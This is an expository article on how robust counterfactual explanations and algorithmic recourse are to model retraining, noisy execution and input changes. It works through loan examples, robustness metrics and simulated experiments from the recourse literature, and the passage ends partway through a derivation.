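# Testing the robustness of counterfactual explanations on simulated and real data

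## What is a counterfactual explanation, and how can it fail?

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of a person's or a case's data for which a machine-learning model gives a different, usually favourable, decision. The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), in which a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and says it would have offered the loan at an income of £45,000. The applicant learns which facts the decision depended on without anyone having to explain the inside of the model, which may contain millions of interacting values. Wachter and colleagues, who were writing about EU data protection law, wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. European case law has since moved closer to this idea. The Court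 of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The judges held that a suitable explanation could include how far different personal data would have changed the result.

Recourse is a counterfactual explanation used as advice on how to obtain a better decision. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) gives the example of a refused credit applicant who could be approved by cutting a debt from $3,250 to $1,000. Ustun and colleagues define recourse relative to "a fixed model", and many of its problems come from assuming that the model will stay the same while the person works on the change.

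An explanation is not always good advice, though. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) distinguish between what profile would have got the loan and what actions would lead to that profile. Identifying those actions takes causal knowledge. For example, someone who moves to a better-paid job also starts again at zero years with the employer, and the model may count those years. Most methods find only the profile, and treat each feature as if a person could change it independently of the others.

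### The score and the decision boundary

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, use a loan example that is small enough to work through. Someone with an income of £50,000 applies for £10,000 over 35 months, and the model refuses; with an income of £55,000 it would have accepted. The model is a classifier, meaning that it sorts cases into classes, here "refuse" and "approve". Most classifiers compute a score and then compare it with a threshold. Suppose, to have some numbers, that the bank ignores the term of the loan and computes

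score = 0.2 × income − 0.3 × loan amount − 8,

with both sums in thousands of pounds, and that it approves at a score of 0 or more. The applicant's score is 10 − 3 − 8 = −1. At an income of £55,000 it is exactly 0. (The usual logistic formula turns these two scores into probabilities of 0.27 and 0.5, so a threshold of 0 on the score is the same as a threshold of one half on the probability.)

The decision boundary is the set of all cases whose score equals the threshold. For this model it is a straight line. An income of £55,000 with a loan of £10,000 lies on it, and so does an income of £50,000 with a loan of about £6,670. For a neural network with twenty features, the boundary is a curved surface in twenty dimensions, but it still separates approvals from rejections. Every point on the approving side is a counterfactual explanation for this applicant, including an income of £200,000, so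 a method needs some rule for choosing among them.

### The search for the smallest change

The usual rule is to ask for as little as possible. Write x for the applicant's data, x′ for the changed version, M for the model and d for a measure of distance, which stands in for effort. The standard search problem is then:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to M(x′) ≠ M(x).

The condition after the comma is validity: the model must really give the other decision at the stated values. For many models an exact solution is out of reach, so most methods solve a relaxed version, in which a penalty replaces the condition:

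minimise loss(M(x′), y′) + λ · d(x, x′).

Here y′ is the desired output, the loss grows as the model's output moves away from y′, and λ sets the weight of distance relative to loss. In this version, the output has to be a score or a probability, because a yes-or-no output has no slope for the search to follow.

The relaxed form goes back to Wachter and colleagues, who minimised λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where f is the model's output, and raised λ step by step until the output came close enough to the target. Because their λ multiplies the prediction term, a large λ puts more weight on reaching the target, whereas in most later papers it puts more weight on staying close to the original input.

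The choice of distance can change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes in all features, after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely it varies in the data. The division keeps features with large ranges, such as income in pounds, from dominating the total, and minimising a sum of absolute changes tends to alter only a few features. In the loan example, even without the division, minimising this sum changes only the loan, from £10,000 to £6,670. For the same model and applicant, minimising ordinary straight-line distance changes both features, giving an income of about £51,540 and a loan of about £7,690.

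Neither is a good measure of effort. Karimi and colleagues note that spending money is easier than saving it, while a distance is normally the same in both directions. Some features, like birthplace, cannot change, and others, like a credit score, change only as a consequence of something else. Methods therefore often restrict the search to changes a person could make, or to plausible changes, which produce values resembling cases in the data.

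### Why the nearest answer is fragile

The smallest change that flips a decision ends up next to the boundary, and the reason is simple. Suppose a proposed x′ lay well inside the approving region. One could then move it a little way back towards the applicant without losing the approval, and the result would be closer, so the original x′ was not the nearest. The argument stops working only at the boundary itself. For logistic regression (a weighted sum like the one above, passed through the logistic formula) Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, give the solution in closed form:

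x′ = x + (s − f(x)) / ‖w‖² · w,

where f is now the score, w is the list of weights and s is the score the method aims for. The usual aim is s = 0, exactly on the line. The figures of £51,540 and £7,690 come from this formula.

A point exactly on the line has no margin for error. If the bank retrains its model and the constant in the formula drifts from −8 to −8.1, the applicant who raised her income to £55,000 scores −0.1 and is refused again. Small errors in following the advice can also lead to a refusal. If they follow a bell curve centred on the target, half of them land on the wrong side. Had the bank advised £60,000, her score after the drift would be 0.9 and the advice would still hold, but she would have needed twice the raise. This trade-off between robustness and distance recurs throughout the literature and is clearest for linear models. For neural networks, Jiang and colleagues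 report that a high score at x′ may not be enough, because the score can drop steeply close to that point.

A second worry about nearest answers is that finding the smallest change that flips a classifier is also a way to construct an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to fool a model. Wachter and colleagues called adversarial examples counterfactuals "by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which popular methods for the two tasks are equivalent. An attacker wants a change that nobody notices, whereas an applicant wants a meaningful one. A search based only on distance doesn't separate the two, and it may return a point that exploits a weakness in the model and resembles no real applicant. This is a good reason to ask for plausibility as well as closeness.

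### Four kinds of change

Jiang and colleagues sort the research on robustness by what changes around the time an explanation is made or afterwards. Robustness always means robustness to a particular kind of change, and the requirements differ across their four categories.

Most work on robustness concerns changes to the model. An explanation is robust in this sense if it stays valid when a slightly different model replaces the base model, which is the one the explanation was generated for. It fails if, for example, the applicant reaches £55,000 after a year but the bank has since retrained on newer data and the new model refuses her. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, add that a lender may also alter the training procedure before the applicant acts. No explanation can survive every possible change, since the bank could switch to a model that refuses everyone,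 so *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) defines robustness only relative to a stated set of admissible models. Wachter and colleagues had already limited their claim about future decisions to models that vary little or that the lender "artificially" freezes for the person concerned. They also suggested that lenders could promise by contract to honour the advice for a set period.

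Model multiplicity occurs when several models do equally well on the same task. A bank might have two models that are right equally often on past loans. It could use one to advise an applicant that £55,000 is enough, then put the other into service, for which £55,000 is too little. This is similar to the case where a model changes, and similar tests apply, but it can happen without new data, and the models may be of quite different types. The problem is harder when the bank has not yet chosen one model and has to derive both the decision and the explanation from a group of models that disagree.

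Noisy execution means carrying out the advice only approximately. Pawelczyk and colleagues give the example of someone who is advised to raise their salary by $500 and gets a promotion worth $499.95. The model stays the same, but the person ends up at a slightly different point from the one recommended. The advice is robust if the model still approves them at every nearby point, or at least the majority of them.

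The remaining category, a slightly different input, concerns similarity more than validity. Two nearly identical cases that receive the same decision should also receive similar explanations. This requirement fails if an applicant with an income of £50,000 is told to earn £5,000 more, while another with £50,100 is told to borrow a third less. Both pieces of advice may be valid. The objection is that such explanations look arbitrary and can hide unequal treatment of groups.

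The border between the last two categories is not sharp. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) addresses uncertainty in the recorded features by requiring a single action to work for every plausible version of the person. Jiang and colleagues list this under noisy execution although it seems to concern inputs, and for simple additive advice they are right, because the two kinds of error have the same effect. If the bank has recorded an income £100 too high, a raise of £5,000 leaves the applicant £100 short of the target, just as a raise of only £4,900 would if the record were correct. In contrast, protection against a changed model is in general independent of protection against noisy execution, even for linear models, according to work that Jiang and colleagues cite.

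*Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) argues that whether an explanation should stay the same depends on the application. If a lender has learned that its old rule was wrong, the explanation should follow the new one. Stability is clearly desirable when the change is trivial, such as random noise in the inputs or retraining on fresh data from the same source, but less clearly so when the world has changed. In either case, a person who spent a year following the old advice has reason to complain.

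### Safety-relevant decisions and the data behind the experiments

Here, a decision is safety-relevant if wrong advice about it can harm someone's health, liberty, livelihood or physical safety. Examples from Karimi and colleagues include loans, pretrial bail, the prescription of life-altering medication and hiring. Ustun and colleagues count lending among the decisions that affect a person's livelihood, though a refused loan may seem mild compared with a bail decision. An applicant who follows a failed recommendation can waste months of effort in addition to being refused the loan.

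Experiments mostly approach such decisions through tables, with one row per person and one column per feature. The same few tables return in paper after paper. The four in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) are typical:

| Table | Subject | Rows | Features | Accuracy of the neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income | 48,832 | 13 | 84.7% |
| COMPAS | recidivism | 6,172 | 7 | 84.4% |
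| Give Me Some Credit | credit | 115,527 | 10 | 86.0% |
| HELOC | home-equity credit | 9,871 | 21 | 72.8% |

The data also include medical tables, including one on diabetes in women of Pima heritage that Wachter and colleagues had already used. In one of their explanations, a woman's risk score would be 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level were 154.3. This correctly describes the model, but it doesn't show her how to reach that insulin level or whether reaching it would make her healthier.

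### The explanation and the model are separate things

Validity does not measure a model's accuracy, which is the share of cases in which its prediction matches the actual outcome. The HELOC network in the table is wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Even if an explanation is valid for that network and every retrained version of it, an applicant who follows the advice and gets the loan may be unable to repay it.

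High accuracy does not make explanations stable either. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the model's internal representation of the data fixed and changed only the final classifying step. Predictive performance stayed largely the same, but the decision boundary moved relative to the data, which changed how easy it was to find counterfactuals and how far they were from the original inputs.

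Finally, a model is usually called robust if its decision about a given case does not change when someone alters the input slightly. This property concerns the neighbourhood of x, the applicant's current data. Robustness to noisy execution concerns the neighbourhood of x′, the data she is trying to reach, and robustness to a changed model involves a second model. These properties affect one another. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that training a neural network to resist adversarial examples can also make its counterfactual explanations more robust. But if no small change to a refused applicant's data can alter the decision, any advice on getting approved will have to recommend a larger change.

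## How is robustness measured?

To measure robustness, researchers generate a set of explanations, change something, and count how many still work. Much of the difficulty is in the counting, because a method can score higher by leaving out hard cases or by recommending much larger changes than anyone would make.

### Validity after retraining

The most common measure is validity after retraining, the share of explanations for which the changed model gives the promised decision. For n explanations x′₁, …, x′ₙ, a changed model M′ and a desired decision y′,

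validity after retraining = (1/n) · Σ 1[M′(x′ᵢ) = y′],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. With several changed models, the experimenter averages over those too. "Retraining" covers a lot here. Jiang and colleagues list studies that train again on shifted data, on different portions of the original data, or from different random starting values. A figure of 80% means little until one knows which of these the experimenter did.

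The formula doesn't include the base model, so it also counts explanations that never worked for the base model but happen to work for its replacement. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) reports validity for both models. One of its tests on German credit data used a method by Ustun and colleagues, adapted to a neural network through a local linear approximation. Only 16% of the explanations were valid for the base model, but 31% were valid for the changed one, so the 31% must include explanations that failed for the base model and can't be a survival rate.

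The invalidation percentage counts losses instead. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, start from explanations that the base model M accepts and ask what share of them the changed model rejects:

invalidation percentage = 100 · (number with M(x′) = y′ and M′(x′) ≠ y′) / (number with M(x′) = y′).

The invalidation rate equals 100% minus the validity after retraining only if every explanation was valid at the start. *Robustness Analysis of Counterfactual Explanations from Generative Models*, by Sahatova, De Smedt and Lu, reports a test on images of handwritten digits that divides the number of changed decisions by the number of all explanations, including those that were never valid. On the two-class task, this gives an invalidation rate of 1.5% for the method CounteRGAN and 19.5% for the method REVISE, which makes CounteRGAN look far more robust. But only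 15% of CounteRGAN's explanations were valid before retraining, while all of REVISE's were. After retraining, the shares were 13.5% and 80.5%. Dividing by only the explanations that were valid at the start gives 10% for CounteRGAN and 19.5% for REVISE, a much smaller gap.

The percentage is undefined if a method returns nothing. In one of the tests by Rawal and colleagues, on school records from Jordan and Kuwait, a method found no recourse for four of the six types of model, so the table lists "NAN" (not a number) for those four. Averaging only the remaining entries would favor the method by leaving out its failures.

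Both measures also leave out how large a change the explanation recommended and by how much it failed. An applicant whose new score is −0.01 counts the same as one whose new score is −5.

### Random misses and the smallest breaking change

For noisy execution, Pawelczyk and colleagues define the invalidation rate of an explanation x′ as

Δ(x′) = E[M(x′) − M(x′ + ε)],

with approval coded as 1 and refusal as 0. Here ε is a random miss and E is the average over all misses. If x′ is valid, Δ is simply the probability that a miss leads to a refusal. To estimate it, they draw 10,000 misses from a bell curve for every explanation and count the refusals, although for some models a formula can replace the sampling. In the loan example from the first section, if applicants' incomes miss the target with a standard deviation of £1,000, advice to earn £56,000 fails about 16% of the time, against half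 the time for advice to earn £55,000, which lies exactly on the boundary.

The result depends heavily on the assumed noise. Pawelczyk and colleagues scale every feature to run from 0 to 1 and give the noise a variance of 0.01, so its standard deviation is a tenth of each feature's range. If weekly working hours in the data run from 0 to 100, people would typically miss the recommended hours by about ten, which seems a lot for someone trying to follow advice. The definition also assumes that the explanation is valid. If x′ lies deep inside the refusal region, both terms are 0 and so is Δ, the same value as for a perfectly robust explanation.

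The rate counts all misses equally, although some people can make up the difference with a little more effort and others can't. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) therefore also measures the effort that the additional changes require. Fragile explanations took more effort to repair than robust ones and were more often impossible to repair.

A different approach is to look for the smallest perturbation that breaks the explanation:

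r(x′) = min ‖δ‖ over all δ with M(x′ + δ) ≠ M(x′),

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation δ. In the loan example, suppose the applicant reaches an income of £56,000, for a score of 0.2. Her income alone would have to fall by £1,000 to bring her back to the boundary. But if it falls by £308 while the loan she needs grows by £462, she is at the boundary too, and the straight-line size of that combined change is only about £555. The measure reports the £555. It says nothing about how likely this particular combination is.

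For a linear model, a formula gives the smallest perturbation that breaks the explanation, but for a neural network, researchers have to search for it. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* uses an attack algorithm that alters the person's starting data until the recommended action no longer works. Such a search can get stuck and miss a smaller perturbation, so its result is an upper limit on the true minimum. Finding a tiny perturbation that breaks the advice therefore proves that the advice is fragile, but finding only a large one doesn't prove that it is robust. Formal verification, which Jiang and colleagues also describe, can prove that no perturbation within a given range breaks the explanation.

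How to measure the size of a perturbation is debatable. The same paper points out that features are linked. Someone whose income drops will probably save less, so a fall in both is more plausible than a fall in income with a rise in savings. The paper therefore measures the size of the initial perturbation and uses a causal model to calculate the effects on other features.

### Differences between explanations

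The measures so far concern validity. For slightly different inputs the usual measure is local instability, which Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, define as an expected distance:

local instability(x) = E[d(CF(x), CF(x̃))].

Here x̃ is a slightly altered copy of the case x, CF(x) is the explanation the method returns for x, and d is a distance. Lower values are better. Artelt and colleagues make the altered copies by adding Gaussian noise, adding noise within fixed limits, or setting randomly chosen features to zero.

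Local instability ignores validity, so a method that gives everyone the same invalid explanation scores zero. The measure also doesn't distinguish welcome differences between explanations from unwelcome ones. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* notes that a small change in a case can make a shorter list of changes sufficient. The new explanation is then better for the person, but the instability score gets worse.

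Scores from different datasets are hard to compare as well. Artelt and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier with noise of variance 1 in each of p features, the instability of nearest explanations under squared straight-line distance is exactly p − 1. Moving to the nearest point on the boundary cancels the noise in one direction and leaves the noise in the others. A dataset with 8 features therefore scores 7 and one with 30 features scores 29, whatever the model's weights. Much of the score reflects how different the two people were to start with.

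### Average case and worst case

Validity after retraining, the invalidation rate and local instability are all averages. The smallest breaking perturbation is a worst-case measure for a single explanation, although experimenters may average it over many people.

Two methods can have the same average robustness but fail in very different ways. Suppose an experimenter tests 100 explanations from each method against 25 changed models. Every explanation from the first method works for 24 of the models and fails for one. From the second method, 96 explanations work for all 25 models and four work for none. Both methods average 96%. But if an explanation only counts when it works for every model, the first method scores 0% and the second still scores 96%.

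A worst-case definition places a requirement on every member of a set instead of averaging over the set. For model changes, Jiang and colleagues describe a definition under which an explanation must stay valid for all models whose parameters differ from those of the base model by no more than a fixed amount. Certificates build on definitions of this kind. For similar inputs, *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) requires that whenever two cases with the same decision lie closer together than ε, the distance between their explanations is at most k times the distance between the cases. This is hard to achieve because, when two very different approved profiles are almost equally near, a minute change in the applicant's data can switch the choice from one to the other, and then no value of k is large enough.

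Sampling alone rarely shows how a method performs in the worst case. Kostrzewa and Zięba test explanations against small random changes to a network's parameters, and describe these changes as "typical rather than adversarial". A method could pass all of these tests and still fail for a model in the same range chosen to break it. Sahatova and colleagues estimate a worst-case version of local instability by taking the largest ratio among 30 or 50 sampled neighbours, but the true maximum may be higher.

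Which version to prefer depends on what the lender has promised. If it guarantees approval to everyone who follows the advice, a 96% average means it will break some promises, so a worst-case standard fits better. Pawelczyk and colleagues object that under a worst-case standard the least favourable member of the set determines the result, however improbable it is, and that guarding against it usually means asking people to do more. They propose letting each person choose an acceptable failure rate. That seems sensible for random misses, where applicants may have some idea of their own reliability. It is less helpful for model changes, because applicants cannot know what the lender will do next.

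An average also needs a realistic error margin. Kostrzewa and Zięba trained five base models on the HELOC credit table, took 250 refused cases for each, and tested the explanations against 200 changed models per base model, which gives up to 250,000 checks for each method. They still treat the experiment as five repetitions, because all the checks under one base model depend on that model.

### What belongs beside a robustness score

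Coverage is the share of requests for which a method returns an explanation. Kostrzewa and Zięba count an explanation only if it consists of finite numbers and differs from the original case. Base validity is the share of returned explanations that are valid for the base model. Methods that work with an approximation of the model often score low on this measure, as the 16% above illustrates.

Distance comes in two common versions. L1 is the plain sum of absolute changes:

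L1(x, x′) = Σ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ|,

where j runs over the features. The scaled version is the one that Wachter and colleagues suggested, with sⱼ for the median absolute deviation of feature j. Kostrzewa and Zięba also divide the total by the number of features p:

D(x, x′) = (1/p) · Σ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| / sⱼ.

The scaling can reverse a comparison. In the loan example, the applicant can either earn £5,000 more or borrow £3,330 less, and the smaller loan is easier by plain L1. If the median absolute deviation is £10,000 for incomes and £2,000 for loans, the scaled distances are 0.25 for the raise and about 0.83 for the smaller loan, so the raise looks easier. If more than half of the cases share the same value, as might happen with the number of missed payments, the median absolute deviation is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Kostrzewa and Zięba use the standard deviation instead for such features.

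Other papers use different scales, so the same distance of 1.5 can represent very different demands in two papers. Upadhyay and colleagues try to measure real effort more closely by learning a cost function from judgements about which of two features is easier to change, but in their experiments they simulated these judgements instead of asking people.

Missing cases distort average distance as well as invalidation. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the method from *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* with a neural network on the Adult income table and found an average L1 distance of 0.04, compared with 1.43 for their own method, PROBE. But the first method produced working recourse for only 3% of the people, who were presumably almost at the boundary already. Pawelczyk and colleagues rightly left such results out of the comparison.

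Sparsity is the number of features that an explanation changes, and fewer is better:

sparsity(x, x′) = number of features j with x′ⱼ ≠ xⱼ.

It ignores the size of each change, so doubling one's income counts as sparser than two minor adjustments. For plausibility, Artelt and colleagues estimate how densely real cases with the desired outcome cluster around a point, and accept x′ only if

p̂(x′) ≥ t,

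where p̂ is the estimated density and t a threshold that the experimenter chooses. The verdict depends on both choices. A plausible profile may also be out of reach for the person who receives it. Plenty of real applicants own a house outright, but that doesn't help someone who rents.

### Counting from the requests

Kostrzewa and Zięba separate two meanings of robustness that a single percentage can blur. Empirical robustness is the average share of changed models for which an explanation stays valid, counting only explanations that were valid for the base model. End-to-end robustness starts from all requests:

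end-to-end robustness = coverage × base validity × empirical robustness.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Two methods each receive 100 requests, and the bank then retrains its model once.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 90 | 100 |
| Valid for the base model | 81 | 100 |
| Still valid after retraining | 60 | 65 |
| Coverage | 90% | 100% |
| Base validity | 90% | 100% |
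| Empirical robustness | 74% | 65% |
| End-to-end robustness | 60% | 65% |

Method A has the higher empirical robustness, with 60 of its 81 valid explanations surviving. Method B does better end to end, because it leaves more of the original 100 people with advice that works. Method A is narrowly ahead again when survival is measured as a share of the 90 returned explanations, at 67%. All these figures are correct, so if a paper reports only one of them, the method that looks better depends on which one it reports.

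End-to-end robustness better measures how many people get help, but it counts giving no advice as equally harmful to giving bad advice. Method B gives 35 people advice that later fails. Method A gives failing advice to 30, but nine of those explanations were wrong from the start, and the bank could have caught them by running its own model before sending them. If the bank withholds those nine, A misleads 21 people, compared with 35 for B. Someone who thinks bad advice is much worse than no advice could reasonably choose A. It would also help to compare the methods on requests that both answered, because A may have skipped the difficult ones.

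Kostrzewa and Zięba found a similar result on a dataset of wine ratings when they tested ROAR-LIME, which adapts the approach of Upadhyay and colleagues to non-linear models. ROAR-LIME answered every request, but only 72.8% of its explanations were valid for the base model. Its empirical robustness was 93.1% and its end-to-end robustness was 67.8%. A simple baseline that recommends a nearby case from the data reached 82.0% on both measures. ROAR-LIME therefore looked 11 points better than the baseline on empirical robustness but was 14 points worse end to end.

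### A perfect score for useless advice

Even end-to-end robustness is easy to maximise if distance is ignored. Suppose a method always recommends an income of £200,000 with a loan of £10,000, whoever the applicant is. This advice is useless to someone who earns £50,000, but it is perfect by all of the following measures. Everyone gets a valid answer. The example bank gives the recommended profile a score of 29, so the constant in its formula could fall from −8 to −37 before the advice failed. Missing the target by a few thousand pounds makes no difference, because the smallest breaking perturbation is about £80,000. Local instability is zero because everyone receives the same profile.

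*On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* proves that robust advice exists for everyone if people can change every feature, the causal links between features are linear, and the model approves at least one profile along with everything in its neighbourhood. A lender can then tell all refused applicants to make themselves resemble that profile. Moving a shorter distance into the approved region can also make advice more robust. For example, *FASTER-CE* (2022) describes a method that searches in a straight line and can continue past the first valid point.

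An extreme profile is riskier with a neural network, because the model's behaviour far from the data is hard to predict. The trivial method could instead copy a real applicant who was approved by a wide margin. That profile would also pass a plausibility test, and only distance and perhaps sparsity would show that the method is trivial.

Some published results come uncomfortably close to this. Pawelczyk and colleagues ran ROAR, the method of Upadhyay and colleagues, with a neural network on the Adult table and measured an invalidation rate of zero under random misses. The average L1 cost was 19.8, against 1.43 for PROBE, which had an invalidation rate of 35%. All features ran from 0 to 1. If each of the table's 14 attributes takes up one column, moving someone across the entire range of every attribute adds up to only 14, so the average recommendation would lie outside anything in the data.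 (The total could stay within range if the researchers split some attributes into several columns.)

The remedy is to compare methods at similar distances, or to plot robustness against distance, as both Pawelczyk and colleagues and Kostrzewa and Zięba do. Such a plot also shows when extra distance does not improve robustness. RobX, one of the methods in the benchmark by Kostrzewa and Zięba, moves an explanation towards real cases that the model approves with a safe margin, whose minimum size the user sets. On the HELOC table, two settings both reached an empirical robustness of 100.0%, but the stricter one required people to move 43% further.

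## What can simulated data show?

The experimenter writes the process that generates simulated data, and so knows the true rule for labelling every case correctly. If advice fails, the experimenter can tell whether the rule changed or the new model learned the same rule slightly differently. The experimenter can also change one thing by a chosen amount and leave the rest alone, whereas between two years of real lending the applicants, the economy and the bank's record-keeping may all change together. Simulated data are less realistic, and the two best-known experiments use only two features each, although this means much of what happens in them can be checked by hand.

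### A rule that rotates

Rawal and colleagues draw two independent features, X0 and X1, from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A case gets the favourable label if X0 + X1 ≥ 0. They train a logistic regression on these data and use the methods of Wachter and colleagues and of Ustun and colleagues to generate explanations for the refused cases. Then they draw a second, shifted dataset, train a second logistic regression with the same settings, and count the explanations that do not get the favourable label from the second model.

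In one version of the experiment, the features keep their distribution and the rule becomes X0 + α·X1 ≥ 0. The paper treats α both as this coefficient and as a percentage shift between −60% and 60%. The percentage reading makes more sense because the coefficient in the original rule is 1. Under that reading, the coefficient runs from 0.4 to 1.6. Changing it rotates the decision boundary around the origin.

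A refused case at (−2, 0) has a score of −2. The nearest point on the boundary is (−1, 1), which adds 1 to both features. If the second feature's coefficient falls to 0.6 and the changed model learns the new rule exactly, the explanation scores −1 + 0.6 × 1 = −0.4, so the advice fails. Adding another 0.25 to both features gives (−0.75, 1.25), which scores −0.75 + 0.75 = 0 and just passes. The person then has to move 1.77 instead of 1.41, or 25% further. Knowing the new rule in advance would have shortened the move only slightly, to 1.71.

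The explanation for the mirror-image case at (0, −2) is (1, −1), which remains valid because it scores 0.4 under the new rule. An explanation at (−t, t) scores −0.4t, so it fails whenever t is positive, which by symmetry is true for half of the refused cases. The same half fails if the coefficient drops only to 0.999, because −0.001t is also negative. A tiny rotation therefore invalidates half of the explanations that lie exactly on the boundary, and a larger one invalidates no more.

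With a margin, the size of the rotation starts to matter. The following shares are calculations for this distribution, again assuming that the changed model learns the new rule exactly:

| New coefficient of X1 | Invalidated, exactly on the old boundary | Invalidated, with 0.25 added to both features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 20% |

The figure of one half also depends on which features the explanations change. If a method reaches the boundary by changing only X1, lowering X1's coefficient invalidates three quarters of its explanations, because they rely on the feature that now has less effect. If the method changes only X0, one quarter of its explanations become invalid.

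In the actual experiment, Rawal and colleagues found that invalidation generally increased with the size of the shift and reached 100% in some settings. This gradual increase suggests that many explanations lay some distance past the boundary. Rotation alone can't explain 100% invalidation for any of the kinds of advice just described, so in those settings the fitted boundary had probably moved sideways as well. The method of Ustun and colleagues recommends only feature values that occur in the data. Its explanations sometimes stayed valid more often than those of Wachter and colleagues, but sometimes all of its explanations failed.

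### Moving the cases and leaving the rule alone

The other version of the experiment keeps the rule X0 + X1 ≥ 0 and moves the mean of both features from 0 to α. The point (−1, 1) should still get the favourable label. If both models had learned the rule perfectly, no explanation would fail, so all the invalidation here comes from refitting. Even so, a tiny drift like the one in the loan example can invalidate every explanation that lies exactly on the boundary.

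The explanations stayed valid under shifts with a negative α, which move the cases towards the refused side, but invalidation increased with α when α was positive.

Rawal and colleagues do not explain this asymmetry, which is the reverse of what one would expect from logistic regression. Some widely used software penalises large weights, which makes the predicted probability rise gradually across the boundary instead of jumping from 0 to 1. Cases close to the boundary, on either side, then count as partly wrong. If α is positive, more of those cases lie on the approving side, and the regression can reduce its total error by moving the boundary to approve more people, which should protect the old advice. The reported pattern would make sense if the experimenters had computed the labels before adding α to the features, because the true boundary would then have moved to X0 + X1 = 2α. But the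 paper describes a fixed rule, so the cause remains unclear.

Refitting can also matter for a reason that more data would not remove. A simulation in *RoCourseNet* (2022) uses the fixed rule

y = −x₂ + x₁³ + noise.

In the first dataset, x₁ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5; in the second, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The distribution of x₂ also changes. The curve x₁³ is nearly flat around 0 and steeper further out, so the best straight-line fit gives x₁ a weight of 1.5 in the first dataset and only 0.27 in the second. Although the rule stays the same, a lender with a linear model would tell people to raise x₁ and later give the increase little weight.

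The paper's proposed method, a neural network trained to give recourse that withstands data shifts, kept 100% of its explanations valid in this simulation and in another where the share of cases labelled 1 fell from 60% to 30%. Each test used only one pair of datasets, so these results don't show how large a shift the method can handle.

### Two groups of cases

Upadhyay and colleagues simulate 1,000 cases in the opposite order, drawing the label first and then the features. The refused class is centred at (−2, −2) and the approved class at (2, 2), and each feature has a variance of 0.5 within its class. The classes barely overlap, and the best boundary between them is again X0 + X1 = 0.

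All the shifts affect only the refused class. The mean shift moves its centre to (−2 + α, −2), the variance shift multiplies its variance by 1 + β, and a combined shift does both. The paper uses α = 1.5 and β = 3 as an illustration. The researchers train the base model on four fifths of the original data and the changed model on four fifths of the shifted data, and generate explanations for the remaining fifth of the original cases. They run this procedure five times, holding out a different fifth each time.

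The shift that both papers describe as moving a mean also changes the true rule here, because the features depend on the label. A given pair of values now has different odds of belonging to the approved class. For someone at the centre of the refused class, the nearest explanation is (0, 0), halfway between the two original centres. After a mean shift of 1.5, this point is 2.1 from the refused centre and 2.8 from the approved one, so a good model should now refuse it.

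Validity fell for every method as the shifts grew, whether the researchers changed the mean, the variance or both. For the method of Wachter and colleagues, it dropped sharply even at small shifts. The geometry of the decision boundary explains this drop. If the explanations lie exactly on the old boundary and the changed model finds the best new one, a mean shift of any size from just above 0 to 1.5 invalidates more than 99% of them. The mean shift changes both the slope and the intercept of the best boundary, although Upadhyay and colleagues describe it as changing only the slope. The change in slope alone would invalidate about half of the explanations, and the change in intercept raises this to nearly all.

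If the refused class had moved the other way, almost no explanations would have failed. An experimenter who happened to choose a negative α could have reported that ordinary advice is almost perfectly robust. The variance shift with β = 3 also makes the advice more likely to fail, because the refused cases spread out towards the approved class and push a straight boundary in that direction.

ROAR, which Upadhyay and colleagues designed to withstand a limited range of model changes, lost validity much more slowly. How much harder its advice is to follow depends on the measure. With logistic regression, the average L1 distance was 4.03 for ROAR and 3.93 for the method of Wachter and colleagues, a difference of less than 3%. By the cost function that the researchers learned from simulated preferences, ROAR's average was 0.89, about eight times the other method's 0.11.

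### Is cheap advice bound to fail more often?

Rawal and colleagues also try to prove that a method can't minimise both distance and invalidation. They split the distance from a person to an explanation into q, the distance from the person to the base model's boundary, and l, the distance from that boundary to the explanation. Retraining moves the boundary by a random amount that averages zero. They assume that q has the same average for nearby and distant explanations. Nearby explanations must then have a smaller l on average, which makes them more likely to end up on the wrong side of the new boundary. Methods that minimise distance would therefore tend to produce explanations that retraining invalidates.

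When one person moves straight across a flat boundary, going further clearly adds robustness, since every extra step adds margin. But extra distance in other directions may not add margin. The point (3, −3) is 5.8 away from the applicant at (−2, 0) and still lies exactly on the boundary, while (−0.75, 1.25) is 1.8 away and lies safely beyond it. The assumption about q excludes such cases. Extra distance can improve robustness, but only if the method uses it to move further inside the approving region.

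Their second result puts a number on the risk. If the boundary moves by a distance δ into the approving region, then

probability of invalidation = 1 − exp(−ρ·δ).

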